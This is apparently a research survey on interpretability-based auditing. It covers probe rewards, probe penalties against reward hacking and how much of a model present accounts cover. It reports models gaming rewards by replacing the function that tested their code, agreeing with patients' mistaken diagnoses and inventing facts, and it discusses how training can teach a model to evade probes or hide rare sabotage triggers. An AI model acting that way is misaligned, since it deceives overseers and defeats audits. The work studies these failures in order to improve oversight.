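The March post concedes that the argument from variation probably fails against a superintelligence that is working out how to subvert the probe. Its author thinks subverting the probe would be very difficult, like beating a brain scanner that detects your lies with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and so expects the technique to remain useful well beyond today's methods. But the exception covers the models that developers would most want to audit reliably.

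### Rewarding a model for fewer hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues tested a cautious version of the idea at Goodfire. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. A pair of probes found individual claims and estimated how likely each was to be false. When a claim looked doubtful, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it, and another probe graded the retraction or correction. These grades made up most of the reward. The researchers trained the probes on labels from a larger model that could search the web.

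The researchers ran the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads whatever the model in training has written. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore can't affect its reward. They also multiplied the reward by scores for legibility and relevance.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations, so about half of the improvement needed no training on a readout.

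The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. The grading probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post describes the result as free of off-target effects. This is nearly right, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

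Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier in this case than evading the probe, but say further optimization might change that. The July review suggests that the honest option was easy to find because a model only has to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. The frozen copy also limits what the experiment can show, because the reward depends only on the text. This makes the method closer to having a second model mark the answers than to inspecting the computation that produced them.

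### Penalising reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that Nanda co-advised, tested a case much closer to the 32-output example. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, earned rewards for solving programming problems but could also replace the function that tested its solutions. It attempted this on 0.09 per cent of problems before training. After 200 steps of ordinary training, it cheated on 79 per cent of evaluation problems.

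The researchers then fitted a linear probe to examples of cheating and honest answers. Whenever the probe flagged an output, they subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. Although the probe classified only about 80 per cent of outputs correctly during training, the model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs. At most three of the 51,200 outputs in each run were hacks. When the researchers instead dropped the flagged outputs from training, which they call *screening*, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs.

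Three runs is a small sample, and the follow-up was less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained the same model for 400 steps and repeated each experiment ten times. With a plain probe penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model finished slightly worse at programming than it had started. So in some experiments, models have learned to satisfy a readout while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

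The probes' training data probably explain much of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the exact hack it was meant to stop, whereas the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own earlier runs, it did suppress hacking, both in repeats of those runs and in new ones. But in the new runs, its scores fell 0.32 (on a scale from 0 to 1) below those it would have given the same text in the original model. The probe had become less useful even though the model was behaving well. An auditor looking for an unknown harm would have to rely on the less specific kind of probe anyway.

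The follow-up also casts doubt on how much initial accuracy can guarantee. The researchers built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, these monitors matched or outperformed real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Because the artificial monitors' errors were random, the model had no pattern in them to learn. The argument from variation starts from an accurate probe, but the outcome of training seems to depend more on what kind of errors the probe makes.

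### How good the signal has to be

The rewards in this experiment make it possible to calculate Nanda's "lower bar". A working solution earns 3 points, code that runs earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. An undetected hack therefore earns 3.5. If the monitor catches a share q of hacks, the average hack earns 3.5 − 3q. If honest attempts succeed with probability s and the monitor wrongly flags a share f of them, the average honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. Honest work pays better when

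q > 1 + f − s

Wong and colleagues give the example of a monitor that is 90 per cent accurate and a model that solves 35 per cent of the problems. The average hack earns 0.8 and the average honest attempt earns 1.25. By the formula, the monitor could catch as few as 75 per cent of hacks before hacking became the better option. If the model solved 60 per cent of the problems, catching 50 per cent of hacks would be enough.

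The formula ignores much of what happens in training, but it agrees with another of their results. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on an easier set. A developer can therefore make a weak readout sufficient by making the honest option easier.

Increasing the penalty is a less reliable remedy. Wong and colleagues found that a stronger signal from the monitor suppressed more hacking but also came with more drift in the probe's scores. In a version where the penalty rose with the probe's score, doubling the usual penalty led 40 per cent of runs to collapse into giving only wrong answers. Screening prevented the drift, though some runs still learned to hack.

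According to the July review, Taufeeque and colleagues found that training was much more likely to produce honest models when they raised both the penalty for deception and a second penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. This held for all four models they studied, and with high enough penalties the honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. The review contrasts this with experiments that rewarded models for the behaviour the probe was meant to detect, so no honest option could earn a high reward. Probes did worse in those experiments, as expected from Nanda's argument.

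Wong and colleagues also applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They used easier problems, replaced penalties with screening, and lowered the probe's threshold so that it caught more hacks. In a medical chat task, where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, this cut the behaviour by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the model invented facts to seem more detailed, it cut the behaviour by only 9 points. The biography probe had detected 68 per cent of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged as the model trained. No method completely removed reward hacking on any task without reducing performance.

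### Keeping other tools for the audit

Training on a readout may spoil it as a held-out test, even when the training succeeds. One commenter on Nanda's post raised this worry and added that companies will probably use any helpful method until someone proves it does harm, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that training might break linear probes but leave other methods working.

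Goodfire proposes to use tools that need little compute during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for testing the finished model. The July review would similarly allow training on a readout if developers keep other measures whose errors are unrelated to the readout's. How much this helps depends on how unrelated the errors are. Suppose two probes each miss 10 per cent of hacks, and a developer trains until the first finds nothing. If their errors are independent, the second will still catch 90 per cent of the remaining hacks, but if both miss the same hacks, it will catch none. Goodfire acknowledges that many of its tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent their errors can be.

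Tools can also deteriorate when nobody trains against them. In one environment that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during reinforcement learning, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They found similar changes when training included no probe penalty. A new probe fitted to the specific behaviour still detected it perfectly, so the information remained available to researchers who knew what to look for.

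### Readouts and accounts compared

The earlier example with activations a₁ and a₂ showed that a low probe score doesn't prove a model is benign. It didn't show that training on a probe usually fails, and the experiments suggest that such training can work well under the right conditions. These include how hard the task is, how large the penalty is and which examples the researchers used to fit the probe. The four-step argument for complete accounts doesn't depend on any of these conditions, so it holds even when honest behaviour is almost impossible to learn.

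The claimed difference in kind therefore still holds, but only for complete accounts. None of these experiments trained a model against a mechanistic account, so they provide no evidence on whether an account with gaps would be harder to game than a good probe.

The experiments also concern behaviour that occurs often enough for training to act on it. In the March post's example, the model cheats about half the time. If the model had a hidden trigger, like the models described earlier, all 32 outputs would probably be good and the penalty would have nothing to act on. Even the longer runs by Wong and colleagues generated only 102,400 outputs each. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in such a run.

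## How much of a model present accounts explain

Nobody has a complete account of a language model. Such an account would include a mechanism that causes misbehavior in one output in a million, even if nobody had ever seen it operate. An auditor with a partial account needs to know its *coverage*, the share of the model's computation that it explains. Researchers measure coverage in several ways, but an account can score well on all of them and still omit the mechanism the auditor is looking for.

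### Measuring coverage

One measure is *loss recovered*. Researchers replace part of a model with what the account predicts for that part, and check how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They compare this with the damage from ablating the part:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_account − L_model) / (L_ablated − L_model)

Each L is a loss averaged over many tokens. A score of 1 means the account works as well as the original part, and a score of 0 means it is no better than the ablation.

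Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 on text that it wrote itself. The loss rises to 8.00 when researchers ablate the part they are studying, and to 2.06 when they replace that part with their account of it. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.06/6, or 99 per cent.

Suppose also that the part contains a hidden mechanism that inserts sabotaged code on one token in a million, and that the account omits it. The account then assigns almost no probability to the sabotaged tokens, which adds 10 to the loss on each of them but only 0.00001 to the average loss over all the text. Including the mechanism would raise the account's score from 99 per cent to 99.00017 per cent, a difference no one would notice. The missing 0.06 could come from tiny errors on every token, or from an error of 10 on one token in 167.

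Omitting the sabotage mechanism from an account can even improve the account's score. If people wrote the test text, it will rarely contain sabotage after the trigger, so an account without the mechanism will predict that text better than the model does.

Another measure is how often the model picks the same next token with the account in place. It has the same weakness, since a disagreement on one token in a million hardly changes the percentage. Researchers can also directly measure what the account leaves unexplained by comparing the model's activations with those the account reproduces. If an account of the valve network treats unit B as always zero, the difference is zero on every input except the bad string.

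### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Researchers can aim for more than a high average if a model is small enough. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

One of the models has 10 parameters, and its task is to find the smaller of two numbers. It is wrong on about one pair in 13,000. The explanation "the model finds the smaller number" is therefore correct on more than 99.99 per cent of inputs, and a tester who tried 1,000 random pairs would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

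ARC's account predicts from the weights which pairs of numbers the model gets wrong. When the two numbers are close together, the model in effect compares a multiple of one with a multiple of the other. The two multipliers differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the model can give the wrong answer when the numbers are almost equal. On a graph with one number on each axis, the pairs it gets wrong form two thin wedges beside the diagonal, which together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 radians. A full circle is 2π radians and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the model should fail on about 1 pair in 12,900, which is very close to the measured rate.

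ARC also has a test for whether such an explanation is full. It measures, in bits, how surprising the facts about the weights used in the explanation are, adds any surprise left unexplained, and compares the total with the bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. Here the explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between multipliers, and 22 for two near-equalities of 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC finds it plausible that training supplied about that much optimization, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

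The next model has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one too. But checking every case separately was already starting to take too long, so the researchers had to use approximate symmetries between the cases.

The next model has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Some of these track the largest number so far, or the largest if one particular number is left out. This helps with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a model with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

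However, most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have denser connections, and ARC can't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built model. The researchers understand a good way to do the task, but they don't know to what extent the trained model uses it. They also ignored small approximation errors, which matter more as the neurons get more complex.

ARC's standard of matching sampling is demanding, and ARC would consider meeting it for the 432-parameter model a major breakthrough. Researchers with other aims might be satisfied with less, but an auditor who wants to rule out a harmful mechanism can't skip 11 of 16 neurons.

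### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

Some researchers train models to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

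The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They ablated everything else by freezing it at its average value over the training data, and accepted a circuit if its loss on the task was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models, which have few or no zero weights. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

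The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Sparse circuits are a big improvement on older work. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and they did not try to explain the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Sparse circuits for behaviours of roughly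 similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-2 was not trained to be easy to explain.

Even so, the new circuits account for only part of what their own components do. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. A circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested uses 4 connections, but its six channels have 283. An auditor looking for unknown harms would have to find circuits without knowing the task. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that researchers could have found the string-closing circuit this way, but they think it would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

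The paper also gives the numbers needed to calculate loss recovered outside the task. The account of the string-closing circuit treats one input to the attention head as a constant. Over all the training data, fixing that input raises the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the output to zero raises it by 0.000147. Loss recovered is therefore 1 − 0.000026/0.000147, or about 82 per cent. The researchers reasonably call the increase small, but about a fifth of this output's contribution depends on variation that the account leaves out.

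The method won't scale to the largest models as it stands, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. This shows that the two models share a usable signal, but not that the sparse circuit covers everything the dense model does with quotation marks.

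### Circuits that pruning can create

A February 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main result and then tested whether the circuits describe the original model. The author trained small sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits in much the same way.

In one task, a search found a circuit of about 10 nodes (neurons or channels) that could continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" and "when mia was at the park" with "she". A second version of the task required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsensical rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Searching for a subset of nodes that gives the right answers can apparently create a mechanism as well as find an existing one.

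The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name in the original model, but attended equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit worked only because it had kept nodes that respond to little except names. Other nodes also worked differently in the circuit than in the model. One circuit used a node to tell questions from statements, although the node's activity in the original model did not differ between the two. Some circuits also gave different answers from the model on sentences slightly unlike those used in the search.

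The post suggests one way a circuit can appear to contribute more than it does. Transformers rescale their activations before producing an output. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the signal for the right answer, and the model then divides the signal by its overall size. With all ten nodes, the result is 10/10 = 1. If researchers ablate nine, the result is 1/1 = 1. The remaining node seems sufficient, though it supplied only a tenth of the original signal. When the author fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

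A circuit can also seem complete when the nodes it omits cancel out. Suppose that two omitted nodes add +5 and −5 to the output, so ablating both changes nothing. A commenter who works on a different method, parameter decomposition, has seen similar problems there and recommends letting an adversary choose which omitted nodes to ablate, so as to do as much damage as possible. In this example, the adversary would ablate only one of the pair and shift the output by 5, revealing that the circuit is incomplete.

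These results are stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training, as the post's author acknowledges. The author also ablated nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The author suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would have been larger, with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Small circuits are therefore weak evidence of high coverage unless researchers also test what the circuits leave out.

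### Single weights and parameter decomposition

A circuit covers one behaviour, so even a perfect collection of circuits would cover only the behaviours that someone thought to study. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from the weights instead, and asked whether they could briefly describe when a given weight matters across all the text a model normally handles.

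The researchers ablated one weight at a time and recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to pick out those positions, for example "the current token is a number between 200 and 300". To score a program, the researchers ablated the weight everywhere except at the positions the program selected. A good program must recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance in this test. Keeping the weight only at the other positions must recover no more than 25 per cent, and the program may select at most half of all positions. Without these conditions, "the weight always matters" would count as a perfect description.

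The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight counts there only if its description holds up reliably on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
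| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps. Coverage also depends heavily on the test, and the figure for Pythia-70m falls from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent when the test gets harder. It depends on what researchers count, too. About 99 per cent of the weights in the Python model are zero and need no explanation. Counting them as explained would raise the model's coverage from 15 per cent to about 99.15 per cent (99 + 0.15). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude zeros from their rates, which is the more informative choice.

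The descriptions are also far from a mechanistic account, because they cover when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases or how it combines with other weights. The researchers tested only weights in MLP layers, so the figures exclude attention.

For dense models, single weights may just be the wrong unit. *Parameter decomposition* therefore rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, and tries to find components such that only a few matter on any one input. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by the matrix

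[3 1; 1 3] = 2 × [1 1; 1 1] + 1 × [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. None of the four weights has an obvious function. But the first component responds only to the sum of the two inputs and the second only to their difference, so on the input (1, 1) the second outputs zero and an account of that input can ignore it.

If the components add up exactly to the original weights, this approach covers the whole network, whereas a circuit leaves out most of it by design. But each component still needs an explanation, and a list of a million unexplained components is no more useful to an auditor than the file of weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also raise the possibility that a decomposition reflects the procedure that produced it rather than the model's computation.

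Three such methods appeared in 2025. According to the commenter on the February 2026 post, developers of parameter decomposition noticed that simple ablations give misleading results, then switched to ablating randomly chosen sets of components during the decomposition, and later to sets chosen by an adversary. This directly addresses the cancellation problem and makes these methods a more promising route to completeness than searching for small circuits, but their developers still have to show that they work on large language models.

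### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed accounts of a commercial language model come from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a *replacement model*, in which millions of learned features replace the MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They studied an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

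With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers had removed prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. By a standard measure of error, the features failed to reproduce about 11.5 per cent of the MLP layers' output. For Haiku, with 30 million features, they failed to reproduce 21.7 per cent.

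To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as *error nodes* and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These steps guarantee that the result matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't measure how much the features explain. The researchers can't interpret the error nodes, and the account doesn't explain where the nodes' values come from.

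Researchers measure how much of a model's output they can trace through features. On one example prompt, features and input tokens supplied 80 per cent of the important inputs to each step (the completeness score), but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt (the replacement score). The second figure is lower because gaps accumulate across steps. If 80 per cent is traceable at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent is traceable across both.

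People also need a graph small enough to read, and shrinking it reduces coverage further. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default setting, reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58.

The parts missing from the graphs are often the interesting ones, such as why attention heads attend where they do. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it chooses "B" because a feature marks B as correct, but not how the model determined that B was correct. The method even misses the induction circuit described earlier. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" appeared before, but not that the model looked for the word that had followed "Aunt".

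An average error of 21.7 per cent can conceal a near-total failure on unusual prompts, including the kind an auditor would want to examine. The researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. They suggest that the features reproduce such text badly because it is so unlike normal prompts.

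The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes some impressive successes. For example, before Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are already active, and suppressing them changes how the line ends. However, Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

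Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the approach. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that the method can find real structure, but also suggests that different replacement models may break down the same mechanism differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that the kind of replacement model Anthropic uses can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features, and find that the resulting descriptions are just as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Using the neurons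 directly could remove the error that comes from approximating them.

### Why self-repair makes ablation misleading

Nearly all of these measurements depend on ablation, which can understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss, as in the earlier example of self-repair. The measurements can also miss a mechanism entirely.

Suppose that components P and Q can each produce a harmful output, and Q acts only when P does not. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, because Q takes over if P is removed and P continues as before if Q is removed. Each component therefore looks irrelevant, and researchers would have to ablate both at once to find that together they are entirely responsible for the harm.

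In a network with 1,000 components, researchers would need 499,500 experiments to test every pair and about 166 million to test every group of three. Large models have far more components. A test that ablates one weight at a time, like the one Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used, would tend to miss weights that have a backup.

Gao and colleagues found mild redundancy in the bracket circuit. Two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same place, so the researchers removed one and strengthened the other to compensate. They checked that this had little effect on the loss, and warned that such rescaling can conceal other things the components do. Merging the layers is a sensible simplification for understanding how the model counts brackets, but an auditor would still have to examine the layer that was removed.

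### Measurable progress and an unexplained remainder

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that the field can measure its progress, although every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and make them stricter as the methods improve. He thinks the main obstacle is partly social, because a paper that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an earlier paper that passed an easier one. His next goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, which he expects would teach researchers a lot about how to explain GPT-2.

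ARC agrees that the field should aim for full understanding, but thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Understanding a model with a few hundred parameters should become easy before anyone can understand one with billions.

Sceptics can point to the same results. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's 2025 forum post announcing the sparse circuits, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

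The two sides disagree mainly about what the measurements are for. A developer who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake can benefit from a method that works on a quarter of prompts. For a clean audit, the score of zero matters more, because the four-step argument holds only if the explanation is complete.

Higher coverage would still help a developer who discards every model that fails. If 100 harmful models each have one harmful mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere in the network, raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the expected number that pass from ten to one. If the developer instead retrains the models that fail, the benefit depends on how easily training can move a mechanism into the uncovered part of the network, and none of these coverage scores measures that.

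## Whether an account checked on chosen inputs holds on all others

Besides covering the whole model, a complete account must be right about the parts it covers on every possible input, which is the first premise of the four-step argument. Researchers usually check an account by running the model on inputs they have chosen. An account that passes can still be wrong on other inputs, as the simple account of the valve network was on one string.

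### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

*Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced the strict test that Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits did not fully pass. If an account of a model is right, some of the model's activations should be interchangeable, so researchers swap them and measure how much worse the model performs. The post applies the test to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

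Suppose that a small model reads two whole numbers and reports whether their sum is odd. According to the account, unit P records whether the first number is odd, unit Q does the same for the second, a later step compares P with Q, and unit R has no effect. The test then goes like this:

1. Pick a test input, such as (4, 7), whose sum is odd.
2. Run the model on another input with an even first number, such as (10, 3), and record P.
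3. Run it on another input with an odd second number, such as (6, 1), and record Q.
4. Run it on any other input and record R.
5. Run the model on (4, 7) again with the three recorded values in place, and compare its answer with the correct one.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and average the loss.

If the account is right, the swaps won't change the loss. But if P instead records whether the first number is above 5, its value for 10 will differ from its value for 4, and the loss will rise.

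The result depends on the chosen inputs, because the replacement values come from them and the loss is averaged over them. Suppose R is zero when both numbers are below 100 but reverses the answer otherwise. If every test number is below 100, every recorded value of R is zero, and the account gets a perfect score.

The test can miss a rare fault even when the set includes inputs that trigger it. Suppose R reverses the answer on 1 input in 10,000, so the original model is wrong 1 time in 10,000. During the test, R's value comes from a random input, so R still reverses the answer 1 time in 10,000, but on different inputs. The average loss is exactly the same, although the account leaves out the fault. A researcher who compared the answers before and after the swaps on each input would find that they differ on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but would probably need thousands of inputs to see even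 one difference.

### Agreement in testing, disagreement elsewhere

Two older experiments on small models show how an account checked on some inputs can fail on others. In the first, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed one. There were 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences nested them at most 10 deep.

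The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, as people do to interpret one. An attention head selects earlier positions by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues took these vectors from 1,000 training sentences and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on new sentences with familiar bracket patterns. On sentences with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

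Another simplification put all of a head's attention on the single position with the highest score. It was faithful to the original model on every test except sentences nested more deeply than those in training. On those sentences, the original model got about 75 per cent of the brackets right and the simplified one did slightly better. An auditor who trusted this simplification would therefore have overestimated how well the model handles new inputs, after underestimating it with the first.

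The analysis suggests that the first simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lost the finer distinctions the model needs on unfamiliar sentences. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it may still drop a feature that matters a great deal on unusual inputs if that feature accounts for little of the variation.

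They found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head, which seems to be an induction head, the model's predictions matched the original's on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it had not seen. They found no gap on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next.

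In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits perform worst. The first is the GPT-2 circuit that identifies Mary as the person John gave the drink to. The second completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description.

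For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, making a million pairs. They ran the model on the first prompt of each pair, but replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on the second prompt. They measured the *KL divergence* between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical. If the model is certain of the next word and the circuit gives that word probability q, the divergence is −ln q.

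For the Mary circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. If the model were certain of its answer, the circuit would be giving that answer a probability of about 0.6 per cent in the average case and about 1 in 2.3 million in the worst. Even the average is poor, perhaps partly because the researchers paired prompts more freely than earlier studies had. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, this is plausibly because parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the sentence is romantic. The prompts used only eight different objects, so the circuit could do even worse on others.

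The circuit for years held up much better. Its largest divergence was 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. Worst-case search is therefore more informative than an average, because it can separate a fairly robust account from a fragile one. However, it still covers only the sentence templates that the researchers wrote.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, relying partly on the 2024 results, that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another, and measures how much the scores vary by chance. A circuit's faithfulness can shift by a median of 5.6 percentage points when researchers retest it on a fresh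 sample of the same prompts, so a small drop on a new version of the task means little.

Researchers who choose between accounts by their faithfulness scores can choose the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran circuit-search methods 30 times on each task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new inputs. For one method, picking the higher-scoring circuit in these pairs lowered performance by 11.75 percentage points on average. This is a mild form of Goodharting, and it affects the account even if nobody has trained the model to pass an audit.

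Replacement networks, like the one Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, have a similar weakness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. The most active features concern pathogens, so an auditor would refuse the request. After a minor change of wording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would allow it.

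One study tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders (networks that imitate a model's MLP layers) in five families of open models. It listed the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, changing one word to a synonym reduced this overlap for the sparse autoencoder to 0.27, meaning roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. A complete rewording reduced it to 0.05, or about 2 features. The overlaps for GPT-2's transcoder were much higher, at 0.70 and 0.38.

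Some of the change may come from changes in GPT-2's computation, which a faithful account should reflect. GPT-2 predicts a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also directly measure how much the replacement network differs from the model, and try to prove a limit on that difference.

### Proving how often a model finds the largest number

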